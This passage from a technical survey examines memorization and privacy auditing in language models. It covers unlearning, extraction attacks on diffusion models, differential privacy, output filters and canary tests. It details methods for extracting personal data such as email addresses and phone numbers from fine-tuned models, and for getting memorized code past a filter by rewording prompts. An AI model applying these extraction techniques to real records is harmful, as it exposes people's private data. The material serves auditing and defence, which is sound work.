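| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |
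| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |

The entropy penalty did no better than plain NPO, which suggests that its benefit depends on the settings. This was not a full replication, because Reisizadeh and colleagues used a different model, a learning rate one tenth as high and no top-p cut-off, and they don't mention the temperature rule. With partial model collapse, the model leaked little but scored more than a third lower than the original model on retained questions.

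RULE's training closely resembles its test, which may explain why its result looks like the best. On TOFU, RULE trains on the test questions and chooses which answers to suppress with the same classifier that is used to score the test. A model could reach 0.041 by learning to avoid whatever that classifier flags on those 400 questions. RULE's score is also far below the retrained model's, so RULE has not reproduced the effect of deletion.

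On MUSE-News, Reisizadeh and colleagues kept the training questions separate from the test questions, and RULE's advantage shrank. With 128 answers, RULE lowered a BLUR-NPO model's score from 0.79 to 0.68. With one answer, it made the score slightly worse, raising it from 0.12 to 0.15. The data, model and training method also differ between the two experiments, so the overlap in questions may not explain the whole change. The overlap is still reason enough to test any such repair on questions, scoring rules and decoding settings that its developer didn't use.

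Rewording the questions can greatly change the measured leakage. In the *Retrieved Exclusions* experiment, RMU cut leakage on TOFU's direct questions from 98.25% to 4%. On vaguer questions that omitted the author's name, 14.55% of the RMU-trained model's answers contained leaks, compared with 15.60% for the original model and 3.60% for the retrained one. RMU had trained the model to avoid leaks on the test's wording but had barely affected its answers to other questions.

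### What further training brings back

A model can also stop producing an answer under every decoding method and still hold the information. Its last layer turns the hidden state, an internal list of numbers, into token scores. If that layer gives no weight to the part of the hidden state that carries the answer, the answer doesn't affect the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is possible, then looks for it by training a small decoder on the hidden states of unlearned models. When asked for the year of a party in a news article, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder attached to an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005.

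They also briefly trained unlearned models further on a small part of the forget set. On MUSE-News, NPO had reduced a score for word-for-word reproduction from 56.3 to 0.3, and the extra training brought it back up to 41.5. Their own method, PARS, penalizes information that a decoder can recover from the hidden states. Its score rose to 26.8 after the extra training. They did not test RULE.

This comparison also needs a retrained model but doesn't include one. A model that had never seen the articles would also learn something from the extra training about the articles included in it and the style of the others. An auditor of an open-weight model should give the unlearned and retrained models the same further training and compare how much of the articles each one reproduces.

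## Testing language models that do not write from left to right

Every test described so far assumes a model that writes one token after another. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in an order that can vary. Its main attraction is speed. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the company's commercial diffusion model, Mercury 3, produces more than 1,000 tokens per second and that early customers use it for support chats and tutoring.

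### How a diffusion model fills in a text

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. Training replaces a random share of each text's tokens with a mask token, which marks a blank. The model learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides.

To generate an answer, the system places a row of masks after the prompt, and the model predicts all the masked tokens at once. The decoding method keeps some of these predictions and masks the rest again. The model then predicts the remaining masked tokens with more text visible, and the cycle repeats until no masks are left.

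An auditor of such a model has to state several choices that don't arise with left-to-right models:

- which positions the tester masks, and how many
- the number of steps, which determines how many tokens the model fills at once
- the order of filling, such as random or most confident prediction first
- the block size, if the model completes one stretch of text before starting the next.

Suppose a training text reads "We discharged Tom Reed on Monday", and the tester masks the two words of the name, each of which is one token. The model considers four names possible:

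| Name | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tom Reed | 0.40 |
| Ann Cole | 0.25 |
| Ann Hall | 0.20 |
| Eve Reed | 0.15 |

The most probable first name is "Ann" (0.45 in total), and the most probable surname is "Reed" (0.55). A decoding method that always takes the most probable token can produce different names depending on the order in which it fills the blanks. If it fills both in one step, it produces "Ann Reed", which isn't in the table. If it works from left to right, it produces "Ann" and then "Cole". If it fills the most confident position first, it starts with "Reed", which raises the probability of "Tom" to 0.40/0.55, or 0.73, and it produces the real name, "Tom Reed".

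The number of steps also matters with random sampling. If the model fills both blanks in one step, it draws the two words independently, so "Tom Reed" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. If it fills one blank at a time, in either order, the probability rises to 0.40.

### Extraction with any positions hidden

In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues extend (*n*, *p*)-discoverable extraction to any set of masked positions. A query succeeds if it recovers all the masked tokens exactly. The usual prefix test is the case where the tester masks everything after the prefix.

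The extraction probability is still a product of token probabilities, but each one depends on what is visible when the model fills that token. If the order is random, the auditor has to average the product over many runs. Luo and colleagues got a good estimate from 512 trials in one check that averaged over different masks. With 50 tokens filled one at a time, 512 trials would take 25,600 runs of the model, whereas a left-to-right model needs one run. The average is valid only if the order doesn't depend on the tokens drawn. The order does depend on them when a method samples tokens and keeps the most confident ones, so the auditor can instead generate outputs and count the matches.

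Luo and colleagues also prove that using more steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery if the order of filling is fixed and the longer schedule only splits the groups of tokens that the shorter one fills together. For ten tokens, the theorem covers a change from two steps of five tokens to ten steps of one, but not to five steps of two, because the third pair would include tokens from both groups of five.

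The proof goes token by token. With finer steps, at least as much of the correct text is already visible when the model fills in each token. Luo and colleagues assume that more visible correct text never makes the right token less likely, so no factor in the product can fall.

This assumption is plausible for most memorized text, but it can fail. If the real name in the example were "Ann Reed", one-step sampling would produce it with a probability of 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. Filling one blank at a time would never produce it, because the model gives "Reed" zero probability once "Ann" is visible. Fast generation can expose a combination that slow generation would not, so an auditor can't assume that the slowest setting is the worst case.

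To test the effect of step count, Luo and colleagues chose 200 masks for which they had calculated a one-step success rate above 1%, and generated 10,000 outputs at each of five step counts. The median success rate rose with the number of steps, which supports the general trend, although some texts could still have become harder to extract.

### A comparison using only a prefix

To compare model types, Luo and colleagues then trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same settings. They fine-tuned both models and LLaDA with one pass through the Enron emails. They then prompted each model with the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number, using 3,000 prompts of each kind. The table shows how many email addresses and phone numbers each model had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 queries.

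| Model | Filling | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, 1.1B | One token at a time | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One token at a time | 16 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | All in one step | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA, 8B | One token at a time | 179 | 23 |
| LLaDA, 8B | All in one step | 9 | 7 |

The left-to-right model leaked 13 times as many email addresses as the diffusion model of equal size. The number of decoding steps made an even larger difference within LLaDA, which leaked 20 times as many addresses when it filled in one token at a time as when it filled in all of them at once.

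Giving both model types the same training may also favour the diffusion model in a leakage test. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models to predict text equally well after a single epoch. The diffusion model may therefore have learned less from the same training, which would partly explain why it leaked less.

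Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that repeated data remained almost as useful as new data for up to 100 epochs in diffusion models, compared with about four in left-to-right models. Results from one epoch of training on the Enron emails are therefore weak evidence about a diffusion model that trains on the same records many times.

Any resistance to memorization in diffusion language models may come from the random hiding of tokens during training rather than from the diffusion method itself. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes these models' efficient use of data mainly to this random hiding, and reports that left-to-right models can match that efficiency with standard techniques against overfitting. If random hiding also limits memorization, a left-to-right model might gain the same protection.

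### Filling a gap from both sides

Someone attacking a diffusion model can prompt it with text from anywhere in a sequence, not only a prefix. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) tested what happens when the attacker has the text on both sides of a gap. They used two diffusion models, LLaDA and the seven-billion-parameter Dream. Neither model's original training data is public, so they fine-tuned both for five epochs on 10,000 sequences from the Pile, 10,000 Enron emails, and 10,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then tried to extract those texts.

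They took passages of 100 tokens and masked half of each. These are the results for the fully fine-tuned LLaDA, which filled one token at a time and always chose the most probable token:

| Visible tokens | Pile passages recovered exactly | Enron email addresses recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 1.95% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 2.20% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 6.33% |
| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 2.71% |
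| Random 50 | 0.37% | Not tested |

The model recovered more than twice as many Pile passages when given text at both ends as when given a prefix, but the counts were only about 20 and 9 out of 5,000. The evidence from email addresses is stronger. On Enron messages that LLaDA had not seen in fine-tuning, it recovered at most 0.12% of addresses under any of the four arrangements, so guessing explains little of the email result. But each arrangement used its own set of passages, which may account for some of the differences between them.

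The models may have retained more of their training data than low rates of exact recovery suggest. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) tested whether they could identify the texts used to fine-tune LLaDA and Dream. They masked the tokens that the model predicted least confidently and compared its predictions with those it made before fine-tuning. On average, a training text scored higher than an unseen one 90.2% of the time with LLaDA and 94.2% with Dream. An earlier method that used many different masks achieved 81.9% and 85.1%.

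Wang and Asokan's strongest attack masks only the email address or phone number and leaves the rest of the passage visible. This simulates an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps from a leak or a court-ordered release. After fine-tuning, LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the email addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers, while Dream recovered 10.8% and 35.8%. Before fine-tuning, neither model recovered more than 2.1% of either.

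These figures may overstate what such an attacker could do. The number of masks reveals how many tokens the address has, while a real redaction may hide its length. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models how Enron forms addresses from employees' names. A model could then complete an address it had never seen if the person's name appeared nearby. Comparing the models before and after fine-tuning can't rule this out, and the test on unseen messages didn't include this attack.

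The models could also recover an instruction from its answer. LLaDA recovered 3.36% of the instructions exactly, and Dream 1.78%. Wang and Asokan conclude that someone with a deployed model's answer could recover the user's question. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested only pairs from the fine-tuning data and didn't measure how often a model can guess the instruction in a pair it hasn't seen.

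When Wang and Asokan varied LLaDA's settings on the Enron email addresses, they extracted more addresses with more steps, in line with the theorem. Keeping the most confident predictions also extracted more than keeping random ones, and temperatures below 1 made little difference.

Larger blocks also increased extraction. Small blocks force the model to work almost from left to right, while large ones let it start wherever its predictions are most confident, as in the order that produced "Tom Reed". This result counts against Luo and colleagues' suggestion that left-to-right generation is the upper limit for exact recovery. Their theorem compares different numbers of steps within one order, so it can't establish which order extracts the most.

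### Whether the two studies conflict

Wang and Asokan also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model, on the same Enron emails. This model can't fill a gap directly, but an attacker can still use the text after the gap. They gave the model the text before the gap, sampled 16 candidate addresses, and added the text after the gap to each one. They then chose the candidate that made the whole passage most probable under the model. The table shows the share of email addresses each attack recovered.

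| Attack | Text available | Llama 2 7B | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable continuation | Before the address | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| Sampling and ranking | Before and after | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
| Infilling | Before and after | Not possible | 40.5% | 10.8% |

When attackers had only the text before an address, Llama 2 leaked 2.2 times as many addresses as LLaDA, so the second study confirms the first on the question they share. The second study also found that LLaDA can leak more than Llama 2, but this compares 40.5% for LLaDA, whose attacker had the text on both sides of the address, with 35.9% for Llama 2, whose attacker had only the text before it. When both attackers had the text on both sides and used the best attack tested, Llama 2 still leaked 1.2 times as many addresses as LLaDA.

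How the same fine-tuned models compare therefore depends on what text the attackers have. LLaDA leaks 55% fewer addresses than Llama 2 if both attackers have only the preceding text, 19% fewer if both also have the following text, and 13% more if only LLaDA's attacker has the following text. A developer could make LLaDA look even safer by testing it with fewer steps.

The prefix result from Luo and colleagues applies to an attacker who has only the start of a record. A hospital that has released redacted records needs the infilling test, because anyone can obtain the text on both sides of each gap. Auditors should state in their written claim which text the attacker has. When they compare models, they should give the attacker the same text against each model and the best available way of using it.

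Neither study shows that diffusion itself makes a model safer. Luo and colleagues matched the training of their two 1.1-billion-parameter models but fine-tuned them for only one epoch. Wang and Asokan used larger models and more epochs, but their models had different original training data. LLaDA and Dream are both diffusion models, yet their infilling rates for email addresses differ almost fourfold. That is much more than the difference between LLaDA's rate and Llama 2's best rate.

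### Models that revise their own output

Some newer diffusion models don't use masks. DiffusionGemma, described in Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), starts each block of 256 tokens with random tokens and refines them in up to 48 steps. It can replace any token until the block is finished. The step-count theorem and the calculation from token probabilities both assume that a token stays fixed once the model has chosen it, so neither applies here. An auditor can instead generate many outputs and count how many match the training data.

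The number of steps also varies between blocks, because generation stops early once the predictions are confident and stable. A block takes about 12 steps on average, or roughly 20 tokens per step. An auditor should record the stopping rule as well as the maximum number of steps, and repeat the test with early stopping turned off.

Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning a left-to-right Gemma 4 model, and the fine-tuned model can still generate text from left to right with only a small loss of quality. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose either decoding method, so an auditor has to test both.

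## Protections that hold for every decoding method and protections that do not

An auditor can test only known decoding methods, and people who download a model may later use others. Some protections hold for any decoding method because they limit what training can put into the weights. Others act on the output, so they cover only the text that passes through them.

### What differential privacy limits

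Training a language model involves chance. The software draws the training texts in random order, and some methods also add random noise, so the same data can produce many different sets of weights. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of each outcome. Let *A* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible weights,

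$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* give stronger protection.

The definition concerns only the weights, but it also limits what anyone can get out of them. The attack on the finished model can be of any kind, such as a million random samples, a beam search or further training on other data. If the random numbers it will use are fixed in advance, the weights alone determine whether the secret comes out. Let *S* be the set of all weights from which it does. When *δ* is zero, the definition implies that adding the record to the training data multiplies the probability of *S* by at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. This bound holds for every choice of random numbers, so it also holds on average over them.

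*Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) calls this property post-processing immunity. It covers every decoding method, including those not yet invented, because generating text only processes the trained weights. The argument fails if the system uses the private data again during generation, for example by searching a database of customer records.

With *ε* = 2, the factor *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> is about 7.4. A secret that would come out with a probability of 10<sup>-12</sup> had it not been in the training data comes out with a probability of at most 7.4 × 10<sup>-12</sup> if it was. The same factor applies to a whole series of queries, but more queries also raise the chance that the secret comes out by luck:

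| Attack | Chance without the record in training | Highest chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| One query for a long random secret | 10<sup>-12</sup> | 7.4 × 10<sup>-12</sup> |
| One guess at a random six-digit code | 0.000001 | 0.0000074 |
| 10,000 different guesses at that code | 0.01 | 0.074 |
| One guess at a diagnosis that the prompt suggests | 0.2 | 0.89 |

In the last row, multiplying by 7.4 would give a probability above 1, so the limit of 0.89 comes from applying the definition to the chance of failure, which can fall from 0.8 to no less than 0.8/7.4, or about 0.11. Differential privacy with *ε* = 2 therefore protects secrets that are hard to guess strongly, but gives little protection to facts that are easy to infer.

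These limits are averages over all the models that training could have produced, so a single training run could still produce a model that leaks more than the limit. But if the average probability per query is at most 7.4 × 10<sup>-12</sup>, no more than about seven runs in a billion will produce a model that outputs the secret in at least 1 in 1,000 queries.

### VaultGemma's guarantee

Google trained VaultGemma, an open one-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start. At each of 100,000 steps, the software drew about 518,000 sequences at random and calculated how each one would change the weights. It capped each change at a fixed size, combined the changes and added random noise, which masked the effect of any single sequence.

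*VaultGemma* reports a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. The *δ* is an extra allowance that applies once to the whole model, however many queries people make. For the secret with a probability of 10<sup>-12</sup>, *δ* raises the limit from 7.4 × 10<sup>-12</sup> to 1.2 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, so most of the limit comes from *δ*.

Even a tiny *δ* matters when there are billions of records. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would fill about 12.7 billion sequences. A procedure that published each sequence with probability *δ*, and otherwise ignored the data, would satisfy the definition but publish 1.4 sequences on average. Training with random noise doesn't behave like that, but readers can't rule it out from the two published numbers alone.

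The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or document. Google's software packed short documents together and split long ones. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit, though it sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times.

If a secret appears in *k* sequences, the auditor can imagine removing them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of *e*<sup>2</sup>, so together they can change it by *e*<sup>2*k*</sup>. The allowances for *δ* also accumulate. For a secret that would otherwise come out with a probability of 10<sup>-12</sup>, the limits are:

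| Sequences containing the secret | Limit with *δ* = 0 | Limit with VaultGemma's *δ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> |
| 3 | 4.0 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 7.3 × 10<sup>-9</sup> |
| 7 | 1.2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| 14 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, and the real probabilities are probably much lower. But the guarantee for each email does not meaningfully extend to a phone number that appears at the foot of hundreds of them. Removing duplicates before training helps if it also catches copies of the number in different surrounding text.

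The differential privacy guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used differential privacy. The VaultGemma report warns against calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was private, because the model may already have memorized personal data during its original training.

Google's memorization test found no memorization in VaultGemma but found some in every earlier Gemma model it included. VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe, so a newer recipe doesn't explain the difference. Its weaker predictions might explain part of the difference, since models that predict text less well also tend to reproduce less of their training data. The theorem doesn't depend on this test, but the test could have exposed a serious fault in the software.

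The protection reduces the model's quality. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, it scored 39.1%, below Gemma 3 1B (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%). Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

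*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap in the factual accuracy of generated text. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 1B 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. Gemma 3 was also trained with a newer recipe, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap in either comparison.

### Adding privacy when the model generates

Because retraining a large model is expensive, Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, propose changing the output probabilities of an existing model instead. They prove that their method is differentially private, and their experiments show that stronger privacy makes the output less useful.

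A private decoder protects only the answers it generates. Anyone with the weights can use an ordinary decoder instead, and an interface that returns the original probabilities also bypasses the protection. Each answer reveals a little more about the training data, so the values of *ε* add up. If each token adds 0.01, a maximum total of 2 allows 200 tokens, or four 50-token answers. More careful accounting can allow more tokens under the same maximum, but the number is still limited. A model trained with differential privacy has no such limit, because generating tokens adds nothing to the *ε* from training.

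A simple version shows why the privacy loss per token can be high. Suppose a decoder gives half the weight to the model's prediction and half to an equal chance for each of 32,000 tokens. One training record could then raise a token's probability from about 1/64,000 to just over 1/2, a factor of about 32,000, which gives an *ε* of 10.4 for one token and 519 for 50. Keeping *ε* at 2 for 50 tokens would limit the weight on the model's prediction to about one part in 800,000, and the output would be gibberish. Better methods can lose less privacy per token, but they have to limit how much one record can affect each answer.

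### Filters that block exact copies

An output filter can stop a model from repeating long passages word for word. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes one that checks every token the decoder could choose next. If a token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list of training text, the filter removes it before the decoder chooses. The filter therefore works with greedy decoding, top-k sampling or any other method that picks one token at a time.

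The filter blocks every listed sequence, but the models still produced near-copies. They changed punctuation or spacing, misspelled a word, or wrote "&" instead of "and", and then continued with the training text. Ippolito and colleagues also found that small stylistic changes to a prompt could get memorized code past the filter in GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant.

The filter made the text noticeably more similar to the original in 0.16% of tested outputs. Removing the most probable token can lead the decoder back to the training text, as choosing the second-ranked token did in the Pythia 12B passage.

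The filter also leaves some private information unprotected. To save space, its list included only sequences that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, so it would omit a phone number from a single email. Listing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes instead of 1.6, which is feasible, but the model could still output a number shorter than ten tokens after words that didn't precede it in the Pile. A filter can even help an attacker, because a phone number that it blocks while allowing similar ones is probably real.

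Ippolito and colleagues measured up to twice as much memorization in unfiltered output when they included near-copies, though their similarity threshold could wrongly include some texts and miss others. Google has since counted approximate matches alongside exact ones in its model reports, and auditors can now measure near-copying more precisely with the near-verbatim extraction probability. An audit of a filtered product should therefore count near-copies too.

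### Ranking a planted secret

Auditors can also look for memorization in the weights without generating any text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) plant canaries, made-up records containing random secrets, in the training data. After training, they rank the planted secret against the alternatives they could have planted instead, using the probability the model assigns to each.

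Suppose a developer adds the sentence "The access code for Dana Brook is 482917" to the training data, with the six digits chosen at random. The trained model gives the highest probability to 482913, the second highest to 482915 and the third highest to the true code. Greedy decoding would miss the true code, because even if it got the first five digits right, it would choose 3 as the last. But someone who could try codes in order of the model's probabilities would succeed on the third attempt, while someone guessing at random would need about half a million attempts on average.

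Exposure expresses this advantage in bits. If there are |*R*| possible secrets,

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

For the access code, this is log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000) − log<sub>2</sub>(3) = 19.9 − 1.6, or about 18.3 bits out of a possible 19.9. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed.

The test needs no control texts because the code is assigned at random, so a model that had never seen it would rank it in the top three only three times in a million. The same reasoning can test a claim of differential privacy. With *ε* = 2 and *δ* = 0, a canary planted once has at most a 7.4 × 0.000003, or 0.000022, probability of reaching the top three. A developer who found one there should suspect a fault in the training software. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, warn of common pitfalls in implementing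 differential privacy.

In one of the 2018 experiments, the canary was "The random number is 281265017". The trained model ranked it first among a billion possibilities, giving it the maximum exposure, and assigned it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked candidate. But the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong and a greedy test would have failed to extract the canary.

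A secret can have high exposure and still be unlikely to appear in a model's output. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in the training data for Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10 bits, which made it roughly 1,000 times as likely as a comparable random phrase. It was still an improbable output, and their extraction methods did not come close to finding it. An auditor should therefore report both exposure and extraction probability.

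Scoring every alternative can be too slow. Carlini and colleagues estimated that ranking all 16-digit card numbers would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor, so they scored a sample and fitted a curve to estimate a secret's rank. To extract a secret, they used a search that always extends the most probable partial secret. Unlike beam search, it keeps the less probable ones for later, so an unlikely first digit doesn't rule a secret out. For a nine-digit number, it needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

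### How far canaries stand for real records

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets. They trained small models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent social security or credit card numbers, and their search extracted three of the ten numbers they studied. Models can therefore memorize real secrets as well as planted ones, but these models were each trained on only a few megabytes of text, so the result is weak evidence of how often a modern model would do so.

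More recent experiments show how much the result depends on the way the auditor plants the canaries. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify questions from bank customers. They added made-up customers with random four-digit reference codes, which the model had to include in its replies. For the test, they removed the code from the customer's message. The maximum exposure was 13.29 bits.

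| How the canaries appeared in training | Times each appeared | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Code visible in the customer's message | 64 | Below 1.2 |
| Code hidden from the message | 16 | 13.29 |
| Code hidden, every canary repeated equally often | 4 | 3.36 |
| Code hidden, other canaries repeated more often | 4 | 13.29 |
| Code hidden, all in the first fifth of training | 8 | 3.68 |
| Code hidden, all in the last fifth of training | 8 | 13.29 |

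When the code was visible, the model learned to copy it from the message. If the message contained a different code, the model copied that one instead. When the code was hidden, the model could get it right only by associating it with the customer. An auditor who planted only visible codes would conclude that the model memorizes almost nothing even after 64 repetitions.

The real data should determine which design to use. If customers write their account numbers and staff repeat them in the replies, visible canaries are a reasonable model. If staff look up numbers that the customers' messages don't include, hidden canaries are a closer model.

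The effect of other canaries is harder to account for. When Schwarzschild and colleagues included more frequent secrets in the training data, the exposure of secrets that appeared four times rose from 3.36 to the maximum. Those runs also contained a different total number of canaries, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The model may have learned from the more frequent secrets that a customer's name predicts a code. Borkar and colleagues saw a related effect, in which new training text made some earlier email addresses easier to extract.

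Planting a canary later in training can also either raise or lower its exposure. The figures in the table come from training with a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. When the rate fell during training, as it commonly does, the median exposure was 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones. A developer should plant canaries throughout the final training run, since a test with a different learning-rate schedule may produce a different result.

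Schwarzschild and colleagues don't claim their results measure the risk to real records. Random codes are more like account numbers than like facts about someone's life, which a model can partly infer from context.

### Audits with stronger canaries

The type of canary can also determine whether a test detects leakage. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write invented company emails at high temperatures, so the emails were unusual but still somewhat like ordinary text. They planted 3,000 of these emails in the Enron data, kept another 3,000 as controls, and fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

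Canaries generated at the highest temperature, 3, were the easiest to recognize as training data, but those generated at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 were the easiest to extract with greedy decoding. A model is less likely to output very strange text, even when that text is easy to detect as training data. An auditor who wants to test extraction should therefore include canaries that resemble normal records, not only those that are easiest to detect.

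In the 2018 experiments, even a tiny amount of noise seemed to prevent memorization. Ordinary training gave a canary an exposure of 31.0, while training with noise kept it at 3.6 or less, even when *ε* was a billion and the formal guarantee was worthless. But when Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Gemma 3 model with very little noise and planted each canary once, some of the new canaries exceeded their threshold for concerning leakage. Established types of canary, such as random tokens and templates filled with personal details, stayed below it.

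That threshold corresponds to recognizing 75% of the planted texts while wrongly flagging 25% of the controls. Recognizing a text is easier than extracting it, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. Noise greatly reduced memorization in both. But the newer result shows that a developer can't assume weak noise is safe just because one type of canary went undetected.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested the case where a developer keeps a model private and publishes only text it generates. They sampled 100,000 emails from the fine-tuned Gemma model and trained a second model on them. Using the second model, they could still recognize many of the original canaries and reconstruct some, though less successfully than with the first model's weights. The leakage can be spread thinly over many emails, so searching each email for copied text may not reveal it. If the first model had been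 trained with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee would have covered the published emails too.

Planting canaries normally requires the developer's cooperation. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a way for an outside auditor to check whether a service trains on customers' private documents. The auditor opens ordinary accounts, uploads realistic documents containing a hidden marker, and asks questions that make the service retrieve them. If the service trains on those documents, the marker should affect the model's later behaviour. The test can reveal that a company trained on the documents, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could extract their contents.
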